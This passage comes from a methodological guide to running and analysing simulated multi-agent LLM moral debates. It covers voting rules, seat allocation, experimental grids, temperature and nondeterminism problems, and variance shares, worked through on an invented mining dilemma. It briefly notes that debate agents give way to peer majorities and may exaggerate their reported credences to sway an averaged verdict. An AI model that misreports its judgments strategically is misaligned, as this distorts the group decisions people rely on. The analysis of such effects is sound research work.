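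An agent in a group also writes and reads more than one working alone, and is told to seek agreement, so the experiment can't show that the other agents' arguments caused the shift. It also can't show what a mixed panel would do. Keshmirian and colleagues list group make-up as an open question and suggest studying it by assigning agents different starting positions.

### What an extra seat does

Adding a second care ethicist adds a vote, and an analyst can calculate that effect from the existing ballots by counting the first care ethicist's vote twice. But the second care ethicist also speaks, which may change how the others vote. The closest evidence comes from the third experiment in *Beyond Sycophancy*, which used 78 moral dilemmas. One agent gave a position from 1 to 7, read arguments from three peers and answered again. The researchers varied how many peers supported the agent's side.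 The table shows how often the probability of the agent's original answer was below 50% afterwards.

| Model | 3 support | 2 support, 1 opposes | 1 supports, 2 oppose | 3 oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13.4% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 17.0% | 11.4% | 8.8% | 52.2% |
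| Phi-4 | 18.2% | 19.7% | 55.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 35.2% | 65.5% | 85.1% | 93.0% |

The two small models gave way more often with each added opponent. The other five mostly held out against a two-to-one majority but gave way much more often when all three peers disagreed with them. Their average rate of giving way fell from 41.5% to 7.3% when an ally replaced one of the three opponents.

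These figures measure whether agents kept to one exact point on the scale, not how often they changed sides, so an agent that moves from 6 to 7 can count as having abandoned its answer. This may be why some models seem to abandon their answers more often under unanimous support than under partial opposition, since a supporter could argue for a stronger version of the same view.

Even so, the pattern suggests that adding a second seat for a view held by only one agent could have a large effect. Suppose the care ethicist is the only one of five agents who favours rescue. Without an ally, it may give up its position during the debate, leaving a 5–0 vote for prevention. If there are two care ethicists, both may hold out and perhaps persuade someone else. Counting the lone care ethicist's final ballot twice would miss this effect, because that ballot would already be for prevention.

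None of these group experiments varied the number of seats for each moral theory and recorded the whole panel's verdict. The deciding agent in *Beyond Sycophancy* had no moral theory to defend and heard only one round of arguments, and its peers never heard its reply. An agent assigned the persona of a care ethicist might resist unanimous opposition better, or drift towards the base model's view as Taubenfeld's partisans did. An analyst can separate the two effects of a seat by running debates with the extra agent and comparing them with the original ballots reweighted to match.

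### Changing the rule during a debate

A voting rule can affect how agents behave as well as how the analyst counts their votes. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules on knowledge and reasoning questions, using groups of three expert personas based on Llama 3 models. Under the four voting rules, agents cast one vote each, ranked the answers, approved as many answers as they liked, or divided up to 25 points among the answers. The three consensus rules ended the debate when more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the agents agreed.

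With the smaller Llama model, voting averaged 54.8% correct answers on murder mysteries, against 28.4% for consensus. On three knowledge tests, consensus was ahead by 1 to 5 percentage points. These averages leave out approval voting, which did badly on some tests. On one knowledge test it scored 43.0%, against 53.3% for one vote per agent, a much wider gap than the 2.3 points between voting and consensus. The other three voting rules differed from one another by 2 to 5 points, depending on the test. Among the consensus rules, requiring unanimity instead of a simple majority changed the score by less than 3 points on every test.

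Debates averaged 3.38 rounds with voting and 1.42 with consensus, although Kaesberg and colleagues describe the decision rule as the only thing they changed. Agents could start voting only after the third turn, while a consensus could end the discussion sooner. Part of the gap between the two families of rules may therefore come from longer discussion, or from the greater number of answers the agents produced before choosing one.

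Accuracy has no direct counterpart in the mining case, but their result on approval voting could carry over. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases, because agents often approved every answer. If all five agents in the mining case approved both rescue and prevention, the vote would tie. An analyst who dropped tied debates would be measuring the survival rate only among panels that reached a decision.

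When one option has broad support, the voting rule may make little difference. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) simulated a referendum in which 77 agents represented the community areas of Chicago. The agents voted without debating, using a ranked ballot, a ballot with five approvals and one with unlimited approvals. The same policy came first under all three, although unlimited approvals spread the votes more widely. The study ran a single round of voting for each rule.

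### The same opinions can give opposite verdicts

The split between majority voting and averaging extends to other rules. As an invented example, suppose that at the end of a mining debate, the consequentialist, the Kantian and the contractualist each have a credence of 0.6 that prevention is right, while the virtue ethicist and the care ethicist each have 0.1. An agent votes for prevention if its credence is above 0.5.

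| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 3 of 5 votes for prevention | Prevention |
| Median credence above 0.5 | 0.60 | Prevention |
| Mean credence above 0.5 | 0.40 | Rescue |
| Prevention needs two thirds of the votes | 60% | Rescue |
| Rescue needs two thirds of the votes | 40% | Prevention |
| Each option's chance equals its share of the votes | 60% for prevention | Prevention in 60% of draws |

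Each agent's position is the same in every row. The two rows with a two-thirds threshold differ only in which option wins by default, so choosing a rule that sounds cautious can also mean deciding who has to make the case for change.

Either the median or the mean can be the closest single number to the five opinions, depending on how distance is measured. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) presents them as two cases of one distance-based rule. The median minimises the sum of the distances to the individual values, and the mean minimises the sum of the squared distances. Here the distances add up to 1.0 from the median and 1.2 from the mean, but the squared distances add up to 0.50 from the median and 0.30 from the mean. Squaring gives more weight to large disagreements, so the two agents at 0.1 pull the mean further towards their value.

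Averaging also assumes that the agents use the scale in the same way. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max put their most likely answer at one end of the seven-point scale in more than 60% of dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 spread its answers evenly. On a panel with mixed base models, an average would give more influence to a model that tends to choose extreme numbers, whether or not it has better reasons. A majority vote avoids this but discards real differences in confidence.

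Another problem arises when agents vote on reasons as well as on the final choice. Suppose each agent supports prevention only if it accepts both that the engineers' estimate is reliable and that an unidentified life counts as much as an identified one.

| Agent | Estimate is reliable | Lives count equally | Supports prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kantian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
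| Contractualist | Yes | No | No |
| Virtue ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Care ethicist | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 3–2** | **Yes, 3–2** | **No, 3–2** |

If the agents vote directly on the choice, the group chooses rescue. If they vote on the two claims instead, and then draw the conclusion that they all agree would follow from those claims, the group chooses prevention. The majority positions are inconsistent with one another, even though each agent's own positions are consistent.

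*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses the doctrinal paradox, also called the discursive dilemma. In one of its examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority accepts each of three claims: that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the loss is bearable. Yet all three workers reject the sacrifice, because each doubts a different claim.

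List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can always give a group complete and consistent judgments if it allows every consistent combination of individual judgments, treats all members alike and applies the same standard to every claim. In the mining table, for example, three agents accept that the estimate is reliable, three accept that lives count equally, and three accept that these two claims are not both true. A rule that treats agents and claims alike must therefore either accept all three statements or reject all three. The group contradicts itself either way, because rejecting all three means holding that the estimate is unreliable and that lives don't count equally, but also that both claims are true.

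List and Pettit's theorem is about yes-or-no judgments, and they explicitly set credences aside, so the conflict between the majority and the mean is related to the theorem but not an instance of it. Their result means that an analyst of a debate has to decide whether the panel's reasons or its final votes should settle the verdict, and this choice can reverse the verdict even with the same transcripts.

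### One parliament, several allocations

The Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities shows how much the voting rule can matter with a larger set of options. Its delegates don't talk to each other. The software scores each charitable project by each worldview's standards, so the delegates' opinions stay fixed when the user changes the rule.

In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities filled the parliament using a 2019 survey of people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates had to divide money among nine projects on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophes. The rule of following only the most popular worldview favoured work on catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages each project's value across worldviews, weighted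 by credence, split the money between shrimp welfare and AI risk. Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money over several causes, and rules that gave each worldview its own share of the budget spread it most widely.

The scores behind these results are rough, and Rethink Priorities warns that some theories, especially deontological ones, may not fit a system that turns every moral view into numbers. The exercise still shows that agreeing on the seats doesn't determine the outcome.

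The voting rule can also determine which other settings matter. In a second demonstration, with equal representation for every worldview, Rethink Priorities increased the assumed benefits of a project on existential threats tenfold. The project then did well under expected choiceworthiness and a bargaining rule, but still not under approval voting. Someone who had tested the assumption only with approval voting would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

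The same can happen with the five credences in the mining case. Suppose a new wording of the virtue and care personas raises both of their credences from 0.1 to 0.4. Prevention still wins a majority vote 3–2, so the wording seems to make no difference. If the group takes the mean instead, its credence rises from 0.40 to 0.52 and the verdict changes from rescue to prevention. Now suppose that the wording stays the same but a new seed lowers the Kantian's credence from 0.6 to 0.49. The majority switches to rescue, while the mean only falls from 0.40 to 0.38.

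## Planning and running the debates

In the mining case, a new persona wording changed the verdict under the mean but not under a majority vote. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one setting depends on the option chosen for another. The experimental design, or plan for which debates to run, determines whether the results can show an interaction.

### Changing one setting at a time

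Changing one setting at a time, and returning to the baseline before changing the next, explores little of the space of possible setups when there are many settings. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, describe this as the most popular form of sensitivity analysis and give a geometric argument against it. If two uncertain inputs are the sides of a square with the baseline at the centre, changing one at a time only moves straight up, down, left or right from the centre, so every run lies inside the largest circle that fits in the square. That circle covers 79% of the square. With three inputs, the largest ball fills 52% of the cube, and with ten it fills only 0.25%.

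Saltelli repeats the argument for general readers in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), using the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only under a particular combination of conditions. By Saltelli's count, about 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 failed to vary their inputs together. Seminar slides from JRC (2010), the European Commission's research centre, had already quoted official guidance that a method should consider interactions and measure each input's effect while the others vary too.

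A simulated debate can hide an interaction in the same way. The table gives invented percentages of mining debates that end in prevention.

| | Consequentialist speaks first | Care ethicist speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Persona wording A | 90% | 80% |
| Persona wording B | 90% | 20% |

An analyst who starts from the top left and changes one setting at a time finds that changing the wording makes no difference and changing the order lowers the figure for prevention by 10 points. The analyst would naturally predict 80% for the bottom right, but the actual figure is 20%. Wording B might make agents engage more with the opening speech, which would matter only when that speech favours rescue.

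### Full grids, fractions and random samples

A full factorial design runs every combination of options. It can estimate the average effect of each setting and every interaction, including those among three or more settings. It also uses debates efficiently, because the same debate counts in the comparisons of wordings, speaking orders and so on. But the number of combinations multiplies with each added setting, and ten settings with three options each would need 59,049 combinations.

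A fractional factorial design runs a chosen part of the full grid, balanced so that any two options from different settings appear together equally often. Adding two temperatures to the table above makes eight setups, and an analyst could run these four:

| Wording | First speaker | Temperature | Prevention wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consequentialist | High | 90% |
| A | Care ethicist | Low | 80% |
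| B | Consequentialist | Low | 90% |
| B | Care ethicist | High | 20% |

Prevention averages 55% at the high temperature and 85% at the low one, although temperature has no effect in this invented example. The 30-point gap comes from the interaction between wording and order, which is confounded with the effect of temperature, meaning that these four setups can't distinguish the two. Running a larger fraction of the setups reduces confounding. With eight two-way choices, a well-chosen 64 of the 256 setups can separate the effect of each choice and every interaction between two choices, as long as interactions among three or more are negligible. Nobody knows in advance whether they are negligible in debates, so an analyst who uses a fraction should run some of the omitted setups afterwards to check the predictions.

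Random sampling is simpler. The analyst runs debates on setups drawn at random from the multiverse. The precision of the overall survival rate depends on the number of debates and hardly at all on the size of the multiverse. For example, if the rate is 80%, 400 debates, each from a different random setup, estimate it with a standard error of 2 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand setups or a billion. Estimates for particular combinations of options are less precise. If two settings have four options each, any given pair of options appears in only about 25 of the 400 debates, too few to estimate the survival rate for that pair precisely.

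Repeating a one-at-a-time design from several random baselines can reveal interactions and takes little extra computation. If changing the wording has no effect on prevention's result from one baseline but lowers it by 60 points from another, the wording interacts with at least one other setting, though the analyst may not know which.

I would not expect a single design to suit every study.

A full grid is usually feasible when there are only a few settings. Random sampling makes more sense when there are many, and fractional factorial designs work best when nearly every setting has two options.

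### The grid for the mining case

The plan for the mining case crosses four settings.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Persona wording | 4 checked sets |
| Seat allocation | Equal (5 agents), consequentialist-heavy (7), contractualist-heavy (7) |
| Speaking order | 4 orders |
| Temperature | 0.4, 0.7 and 1 |

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 setups, or 720 debates with five repeats of each. Changing one factor at a time from a single baseline would cover only 11 of the 144 setups. With the same 720 debates, each of those 11 would get about 65, and a comparison between two wordings would have a standard error of about 7 points at a rate of 80%. In the full grid, each wording appears in 180 debates, so the standard error falls to about 4 points.

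In the two larger panels, the favoured view has three seats and every other view has one. A speaking order for five agents doesn't specify where two extra consequentialists should speak. If all three consequentialists speak in a row, the panel differs from the equal one in the length of its opening case as well as in its seats. The plan could instead assign the extra agents random places in the order and record those places.

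With three rounds and a ballot, a five-agent debate takes 20 model calls and a seven-agent debate takes 28. The 240 five-agent debates and 480 seven-agent debates therefore take 240 × 20 + 480 × 28 = 18,240 calls. Larger panels also cost more per call, because every agent rereads a longer transcript. We assume 600 tokens for the persona and dilemma, 300 tokens added to the transcript by each speech, and 800 tokens of output per call, including any hidden reasoning. A seven-agent debate then has 1.4 times as many calls as a five-agent one but almost 1.9 times as much input.

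The whole grid would cost about $1,200 with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* prices at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token. Reusing stored prompts would lower the cost of either model, and longer reasoning would raise it.

The grid leaves out the base model and the framing of the question. Crossing it with two framings would double the number of debates. The analyst can instead randomly assign half of the 720 debates to each framing, and do the same with the order of options on the ballot. This still allows a comparison of 360 debates per framing, but it can't show much about how framing affects any one setup, because each setup would have only two or three debates under each framing. Each base model warrants its own full grid, for the same reasons that the choice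 of model is hard to treat as a nuisance variable.

### Applying voting rules afterwards

Wording, seats, order and temperature can all change what the agents say, so testing them requires new debates. An aggregation rule only combines ballots, so if every agent reports both a vote and a credence, the analyst can store the ballots and apply three rules to each debate: a simple majority, a mean credence above 0.5, and a two-thirds majority for prevention. That gives 2,160 verdicts without another model call, although the three verdicts from each debate aren't independent.

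Adding the median credence would be pointless here. If agents vote for prevention exactly when their credence is above 0.5, the median on an odd-sized panel is above 0.5 exactly when the majority votes for prevention.

This shortcut works only if the agents don't know the rule. In the earlier panel, three agents had a credence of 0.6 in prevention and two had 0.1, so the mean was 0.40 and rescue won. Agents that know their credences will be averaged have a reason to exaggerate. If the three supporters of prevention report 1.0, the mean rises to 0.64 and prevention wins. If the other two respond by reporting zero, the mean is still 0.60, and averaging now gives the same result as a majority vote because everyone has exaggerated fully.

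Knowing the rule could also affect the speeches, since an agent that needs two thirds of the panel has more members to persuade than one that needs half. The number of rounds must be fixed too, unlike in Kaesberg and colleagues' experiment, where consensus could end a discussion early. Studying announced rules requires treating the rule as a fifth setting, which means 2,160 separate debates and 54,720 calls. Agents that aren't told the rule may still assume a majority vote, so an analyst can use the stored ballots to compare the results each rule gives for the same votes, but not to learn how a panel would behave under each rule.

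### What repeats buy

If a setup's true chance of ending in prevention is 80%, the share observed in its repeats has the following standard errors.

| Repeats per setup | Standard error | Debates in the full grid |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 points | 720 |
| 10 | 13 points | 1,440 |
| 20 | 9 points | 2,880 |
| 100 | 4 points | 14,400 |

Five repeats therefore give little information about any one setup. Even if all 144 setups had a true rate of exactly 80%, rescue would win at least three of the five debates in about eight of them. Those results would be due to chance, so an analyst would be wrong to attribute them to the setups' wordings and orders. The average over the whole grid is much more precise, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

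GPT-5 showed the same contrast between averages and single cases on a different task. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the model three times on 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

When the multiverse is too large to run in full, the analyst has to choose between more setups and more repeats. For a random sample of *m* setups with *r* repeats each, the standard error of the overall rate is about

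√((*B* + *W*/*r*)/*m*),

where *B* is the variance of the true rates across setups and *W* is the average variance from luck within a setup. With invented values of *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.12, 720 debates give a standard error of 1.5 points when each comes from a different setup, 2.1 points with 144 setups and five repeats, and 3.6 points with 36 setups and 20 repeats. One debate per setup is best for the overall rate, but only repeats can separate luck from the effect of the settings.

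An analyst can also run five repeats of every setup and then add more where the results are close. The plan should include the rule for adding repeats, since stopping as soon as a setup gives the desired verdict would bias the result. Each setup should still count equally in the average, or those with close results will carry extra weight because they had more debates.

### Services that ignore the temperature

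The temperature row of the grid is now harder to run. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from a request unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature for Claude Fable 5.2, and some values produce an error. Google deprecated the parameter for its Gemini models in July 2026.

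An ignored temperature setting is harder to notice than an error. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list models for which the service ignores any custom temperature, and OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many companies' models, ignores it for Claude Opus 4.7. The software developer Schmalbach points out in a blog post on Gemini 3.6 Flash that a successful request doesn't show that the setting had any effect. In the mining case, the runs at all three temperatures would use the same setting, and the analyst would report that temperature makes no difference.

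To test whether the temperature setting has any effect, the analyst can run a pilot, sending one open-ended prompt 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest, then comparing how much the texts vary. A yes-or-no question is a poor choice because a model that strongly favors one answer will give it at both temperatures, even if the setting works.

Some models accept a temperature setting but can work badly at values other than the default. Google Cloud strongly recommends 1.0 for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may cause loops or worse output. For that model, 0.4 and 1.0 aren't interchangeable, and a multiverse that includes them as equivalent options contains setups Google warns against.

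If the chosen base model has no working temperature control, the analyst can drop the temperature row. Running the remaining 48 setups 15 times each still gives 720 debates, and the standard error for a single setup falls from 18 points to 10. Varying reasoning effort is not a substitute, because more reasoning may improve the arguments as well as change how random they are. Researchers who need several temperatures can run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines.

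### Runs that do not repeat

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a debate reproducible. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and identical prompts. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6% of the questions in a navigation task, but to only 50% of those in college mathematics. Its wording varied between runs on every mathematics question. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, which is a problem for debates because agents write speeches.

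The cause is mostly rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to the way services process several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size changes with demand, which changes how the computer groups its additions. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change which of two candidate words scores higher when their scores are nearly equal.

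Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In a debate, every later speaker would read the changed text, so a small difference in the opening speech could grow over three rounds.

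People who run their own models can fix this. After Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes similar work on SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

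Customers of a commercial service can't make that change. Some services accept a seed, as a sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* shows, but Atil and colleagues fixed the seed and their models' outputs still varied. A more realistic aim is for someone else to get similar percentages from new debates, and to check the original percentages using stored prompts, transcripts and ballots.

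### Models that change during a study

A base model can also change between the first debate and the last. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026 and retired it on October 8, after which the service automatically redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google has announced that it will do the same with Gemini 4 Argon from December 15, two months after its general release. Code written for the old model keeps working, and researchers cannot detect the switch from the verdicts alone.

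General model names carry a similar risk. "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to one model in January 2026 and another in May, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol. The analyst should use the most specific name available and save the model name returned with each response.

If all the equal-seat debates ran in the first week and the others in the second, a change in the model between the weeks would look like an effect of seat allocation. Running the grid in five blocks, each containing one debate from every setup in random order, is safer. A change between blocks then affects all 144 setups alike, and comparing the blocks may reveal it. Repeating a few fixed prompts every day gives an earlier warning.

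### Refusals and unreadable ballots

Some debates will end without a verdict. An agent may refuse to discuss letting someone die, or answer the ballot with a paragraph about how hard the choice is. Token limits can also leave a ballot empty. Anthropic warns that reasoning counts towards the limit on a response, so Claude Fable 5.2 can reach a low limit before it writes any text. These empty ballots are not evidence of the agent's moral view, and a higher limit should prevent them.

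Anthropic's service marks refusals with a separate code, so the analyst can count them without guessing from the text. It also lets developers send declined requests to another model automatically. The analyst should leave this option off, because otherwise one model might play the Kantian in the first round and a different one in the second.

If a ballot is unreadable, the plan can allow a fixed number of new attempts at the ballot alone, using the same transcript. Rerunning the whole debate would replace it with a different one, and if difficult debates produce unreadable ballots more often, the replacements would make the panel look more decisive than it is. A person should also check the output of the program that reads the ballots against a sample of ballots from every persona, including some that the program read without trouble. Atil and colleagues found much more agreement in the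 extracted answers than in the raw text, but warn that their extraction program relied on many hand-written rules.

A debate can have a verdict even when a ballot is missing. If three of five agents have voted for prevention, the missing fifth vote can't change the majority verdict, though it could change the mean credence. The analyst should then record a verdict under the majority rule and none under the mean-credence rule.

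Dropping the remaining failures would be harmless only if they were unrelated to the verdict, and they may well be related. For instance, the care ethicist might refuse most often in debates that are heading towards prevention. Bounds show how much this could matter. If 60 of the 720 debates have no majority verdict and prevention wins 495 of the other 660 (75%), the true figure lies between 69%, if all 60 would have ended in rescue, and 77%, if all 60 would have ended in prevention. Repeating the calculation for each seat allocation and persona wording shows whether the failures are concentrated in a few setups, where the bounds could be much wider.

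## Calculating how often a verdict survives

Once the grid has run, the analyst has five verdicts for every specification. The aggregation rule counts as a setting here, so the 144 setups and three rules make 432 specifications and 2,160 verdicts. The results below are invented, like the rest of the mining example, and assume for simplicity that every debate produces a verdict under every rule.

### A formula for the survival rate

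Suppose specification *s* has *r_s* verdicts, of which *k_s* are for prevention. The survival rate of prevention is

*S* = Σ_s *w_s* (*k_s* / *r_s*),

where the weights *w_s* add up to 1. The simplest choice is to weight all specifications equally, which makes each weight 1/432. Prevention wins 1,620 of the 2,160 verdicts, and since every specification has the same number of verdicts, its survival rate is 1,620/2,160, or 75%. The survival rate of rescue is the other 25%. If the region had run a single debate and got "rescue", 25% would be the figure to report beside it.

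Counting verdicts gives a different answer from the formula when some specifications have more repeats than others. Suppose prevention wins all five debates in one specification. Another looks close, so the analyst runs it 20 times, and prevention wins ten. Prevention has 15 of the 25 verdicts, or 60%, but the formula averages the two specifications' rates (100% and 50%) and gives 75%. It weights the specifications equally because extra repeats make a rate more precise but don't make its specification more important.

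### Results for the mining case

| Seat allocation | Verdicts for prevention | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist-heavy | 684 of 720 | 95% |
| Equal | 648 of 720 | 90% |
| Contractualist-heavy | 288 of 720 | 40% |
| All three | 1,620 of 2,160 | 75% |

No panel has a survival rate close to the 75% average. Someone who saw only the average would expect prevention to win most debates on a contractualist-heavy panel, but rescue wins 60% of them. The average also depends on which panels the analyst thought to include. Adding a panel heavy in care ethicists, with a rate of 20%, would lower the average to 61% without changing the other three rates.

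Equal weights treat the three allocations as equally good ways to represent the moral theories. Readers who disagree can apply their own weights without running any new debates. Putting half the weight on the equal panel and a quarter on each of the others gives 79%. If the other two panels share the remaining weight equally, rescue comes out ahead only when the contractualist-heavy panel has more than 81% of the weight. Readers who find contractualism attractive but are unsure how much weight to give it can use this threshold, which can't be worked out from the 75% alone.

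With the equal panel, prevention wins 150, 162, 166 and 170 of 180 verdicts under the four speaking orders, or 83%, 90%, 92% and 94%. So a region that had already decided to give each theory one seat would usually get the same verdict with any of these orders, and its remaining doubts would be about that decision.

### Drawing the curve when each point is a proportion

In a specification curve for debates, each point is the share of a specification's repeats that end in a prevention verdict. With five repeats, that share can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so the curve moves in steps.

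A plot of the setups sorted by share would rise in steps even if no setting had any effect. If all 144 setups had a true rate of 75% under majority voting, chance alone would give about 34 of them a share of 100% and about 15 a share of 40% or less.

*A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports* (Hall, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes several variants of the curve. Some draw an error band around the estimates. One draws the band around the results expected if there were no effect, which suits debates with few repeats. To build this kind of band, the analyst can simulate the grid 1,000 times with the same rate in every setup, sort each simulated set of results, and shade the range that contains 95% of the simulated curves. The settings probably affect the results if the real curve leaves the shaded area.

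Another variant sorts the points by setting instead of by result. Sorting the mining results by seat allocation, then by result within each allocation, would give three short curves, with the contractualist-heavy one well below the others. A histogram would have two humps for the same reason. Hall and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an analysis of mortgage lending, where estimates fell into two groups depending on whether the model included the applicant's race and marital status.

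The analyst can also merge specifications before plotting. Averaging over wordings and temperatures leaves 12 combinations of seats and speaking order with 60 debates each, which cuts the largest possible standard error of a point from 22 percentage points to 6.5. However, the analyst can no longer tell from a merged point whether the wording made a difference.

### How much of the variation each setting explains

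Code prevention as 1 and rescue as 0. The variance of all 2,160 verdicts is then 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The part that comes from seat allocation is the variance of the three panels' rates around their average:

((0.95 − 0.75)² + (0.90 − 0.75)² + (0.40 − 0.75)²) / 3 = 0.0617.

Dividing 0.0617 by 0.1875 gives a variance share of 33%. The contractualist-heavy panel contributes about two thirds of that.

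Seat allocation can reverse the usual verdict yet explains only a third of the variance, because verdicts with only two possible values contain a great deal of luck, which no setting can explain. Suppose the repeats show that luck within specifications contributes 0.0975 to the variance. The settings then contribute the remaining 0.09, and seat allocation makes up 69% of that. An analyst should report both shares, since a reader can't work out one from the other without knowing how much of the variance is luck.

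A simple estimate of the luck in one specification is its observed share of verdicts for prevention times its observed share for rescue, which is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 when prevention wins four of five repeats. With *r* repeats, this estimate is on average only (*r* − 1)/*r* of the true value. With five repeats it is therefore a fifth too low on average, and that fifth is wrongly attributed to the settings. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects this bias and gives 0.20 in the example.

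Variance shares also depend on the options in the grid. If the third panel had a rate of 85% instead of 40%, the share for seat allocation would fall from 33% to 2%, even if the other two panels' results stayed the same. The 33% therefore applies only to these three allocations and can't show how much seat allocation matters in general. Similarly, if wording explains almost none of the variance, the four wordings tested may have been too much alike.

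For speaking order on the equal panel, the variance between the four rates is 0.0017, about 2% of that panel's total of 0.09. Most of this could be noise, because if speaking order had no effect and the three rules always agreed, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0011 between four groups of 60 debates.

### Settings that matter only together

The variance share of a single setting is also called its first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. For a setting *X* and a result *Y*, it is

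first-order index = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*).

Here E[*Y* | *X*] is the average result for each option of *X*, taken over all the other settings. The index leaves out anything *X* does only in combination with other settings. The total index includes it:

total index = E[Var(*Y* | all settings except *X*)] / Var(*Y*).

The analyst calculates the total index of a setting *X* by fixing every other setting, measuring how much the result varies as *X* changes, and averaging this over all combinations of the other settings. A setting whose total index is well above its first-order index interacts with other settings.

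In the following invented case, the settings have large effects that disappear from the averages.

| | Consequentialist speaks first | Care ethicist speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Persona wording A | 90% | 10% |
| Persona wording B | 10% | 90% |

Changing either the wording or the speaking order alone always shifts prevention's win rate by 80 percentage points. An analyst who looked only at averages would miss this, because prevention wins 50% of debates under each wording and under each speaking order. This pattern could occur if wording A made agents defer to the opening speaker and wording B made them look for faults in the opening speech. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models differ in how readily they defer, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini much more likely than Claude to repeat an earlier speaker's verdict.

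The next table compares this case with the earlier one, where prevention won 80% or 90% of debates in three of the four setups but only 20% in the fourth, which used wording B and had the care ethicist speak first. The indices use each setup's true rate as the result, to exclude chance, and the percentages are rounded.

| Index | Earlier case | New case |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, first-order | 26% | 0% |
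| Speaking order, first-order | 47% | 0% |
| Interaction of the two | 26% | 100% |
| Wording, total | 53% | 100% |
| Speaking order, total | 74% | 100% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction counts towards both settings. Changing one setting at a time from the first cell missed most of the interaction in the earlier case, but would immediately detect a large effect in the new one. The averages from a full grid would miss that effect, so an analyst with a full grid should calculate both kinds of index, or at least look at the two-way tables.

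With a full grid and equal repeats, the analyst can calculate all of these directly from averages. For a larger multiverse, a common method is to draw two lists of *N* random setups, then make one more list for each setting by copying that setting's values from the second list into the first. With *d* settings, this takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs. Ten settings and 1,000 setups per list would need 12,000 debates, compared with 59,049 for a single pass through a full grid with three options per setting.

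The split into separate shares assumes that the settings vary independently. If the multiverse includes a synchronous format, which has no speaking order, the share for order has no clear meaning. The simplest solution is to calculate the indices separately for each format.

### Three verdicts from one debate

The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives too small an error for the 75%. It gives √(0.1875/2,160), or 0.9 percentage points, because it treats the 2,160 verdicts as independent. They come from only 720 debates, with three rules applied to the same ballots. If all five agents vote for prevention with high credence, for example, all three rules give prevention. If the rules always agreed, the second and third verdicts would add no information, and the standard error would be √(0.1875/720), or 1.6 points.

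The standard error is slightly lower if the rules disagree in some debates. The analyst can average the three verdicts from each debate, which gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and calculate the standard error from those 720 averages. If the rules disagree in a tenth of debates, the standard error is 1.5 points. This is a clustered standard error, with each debate as a cluster.

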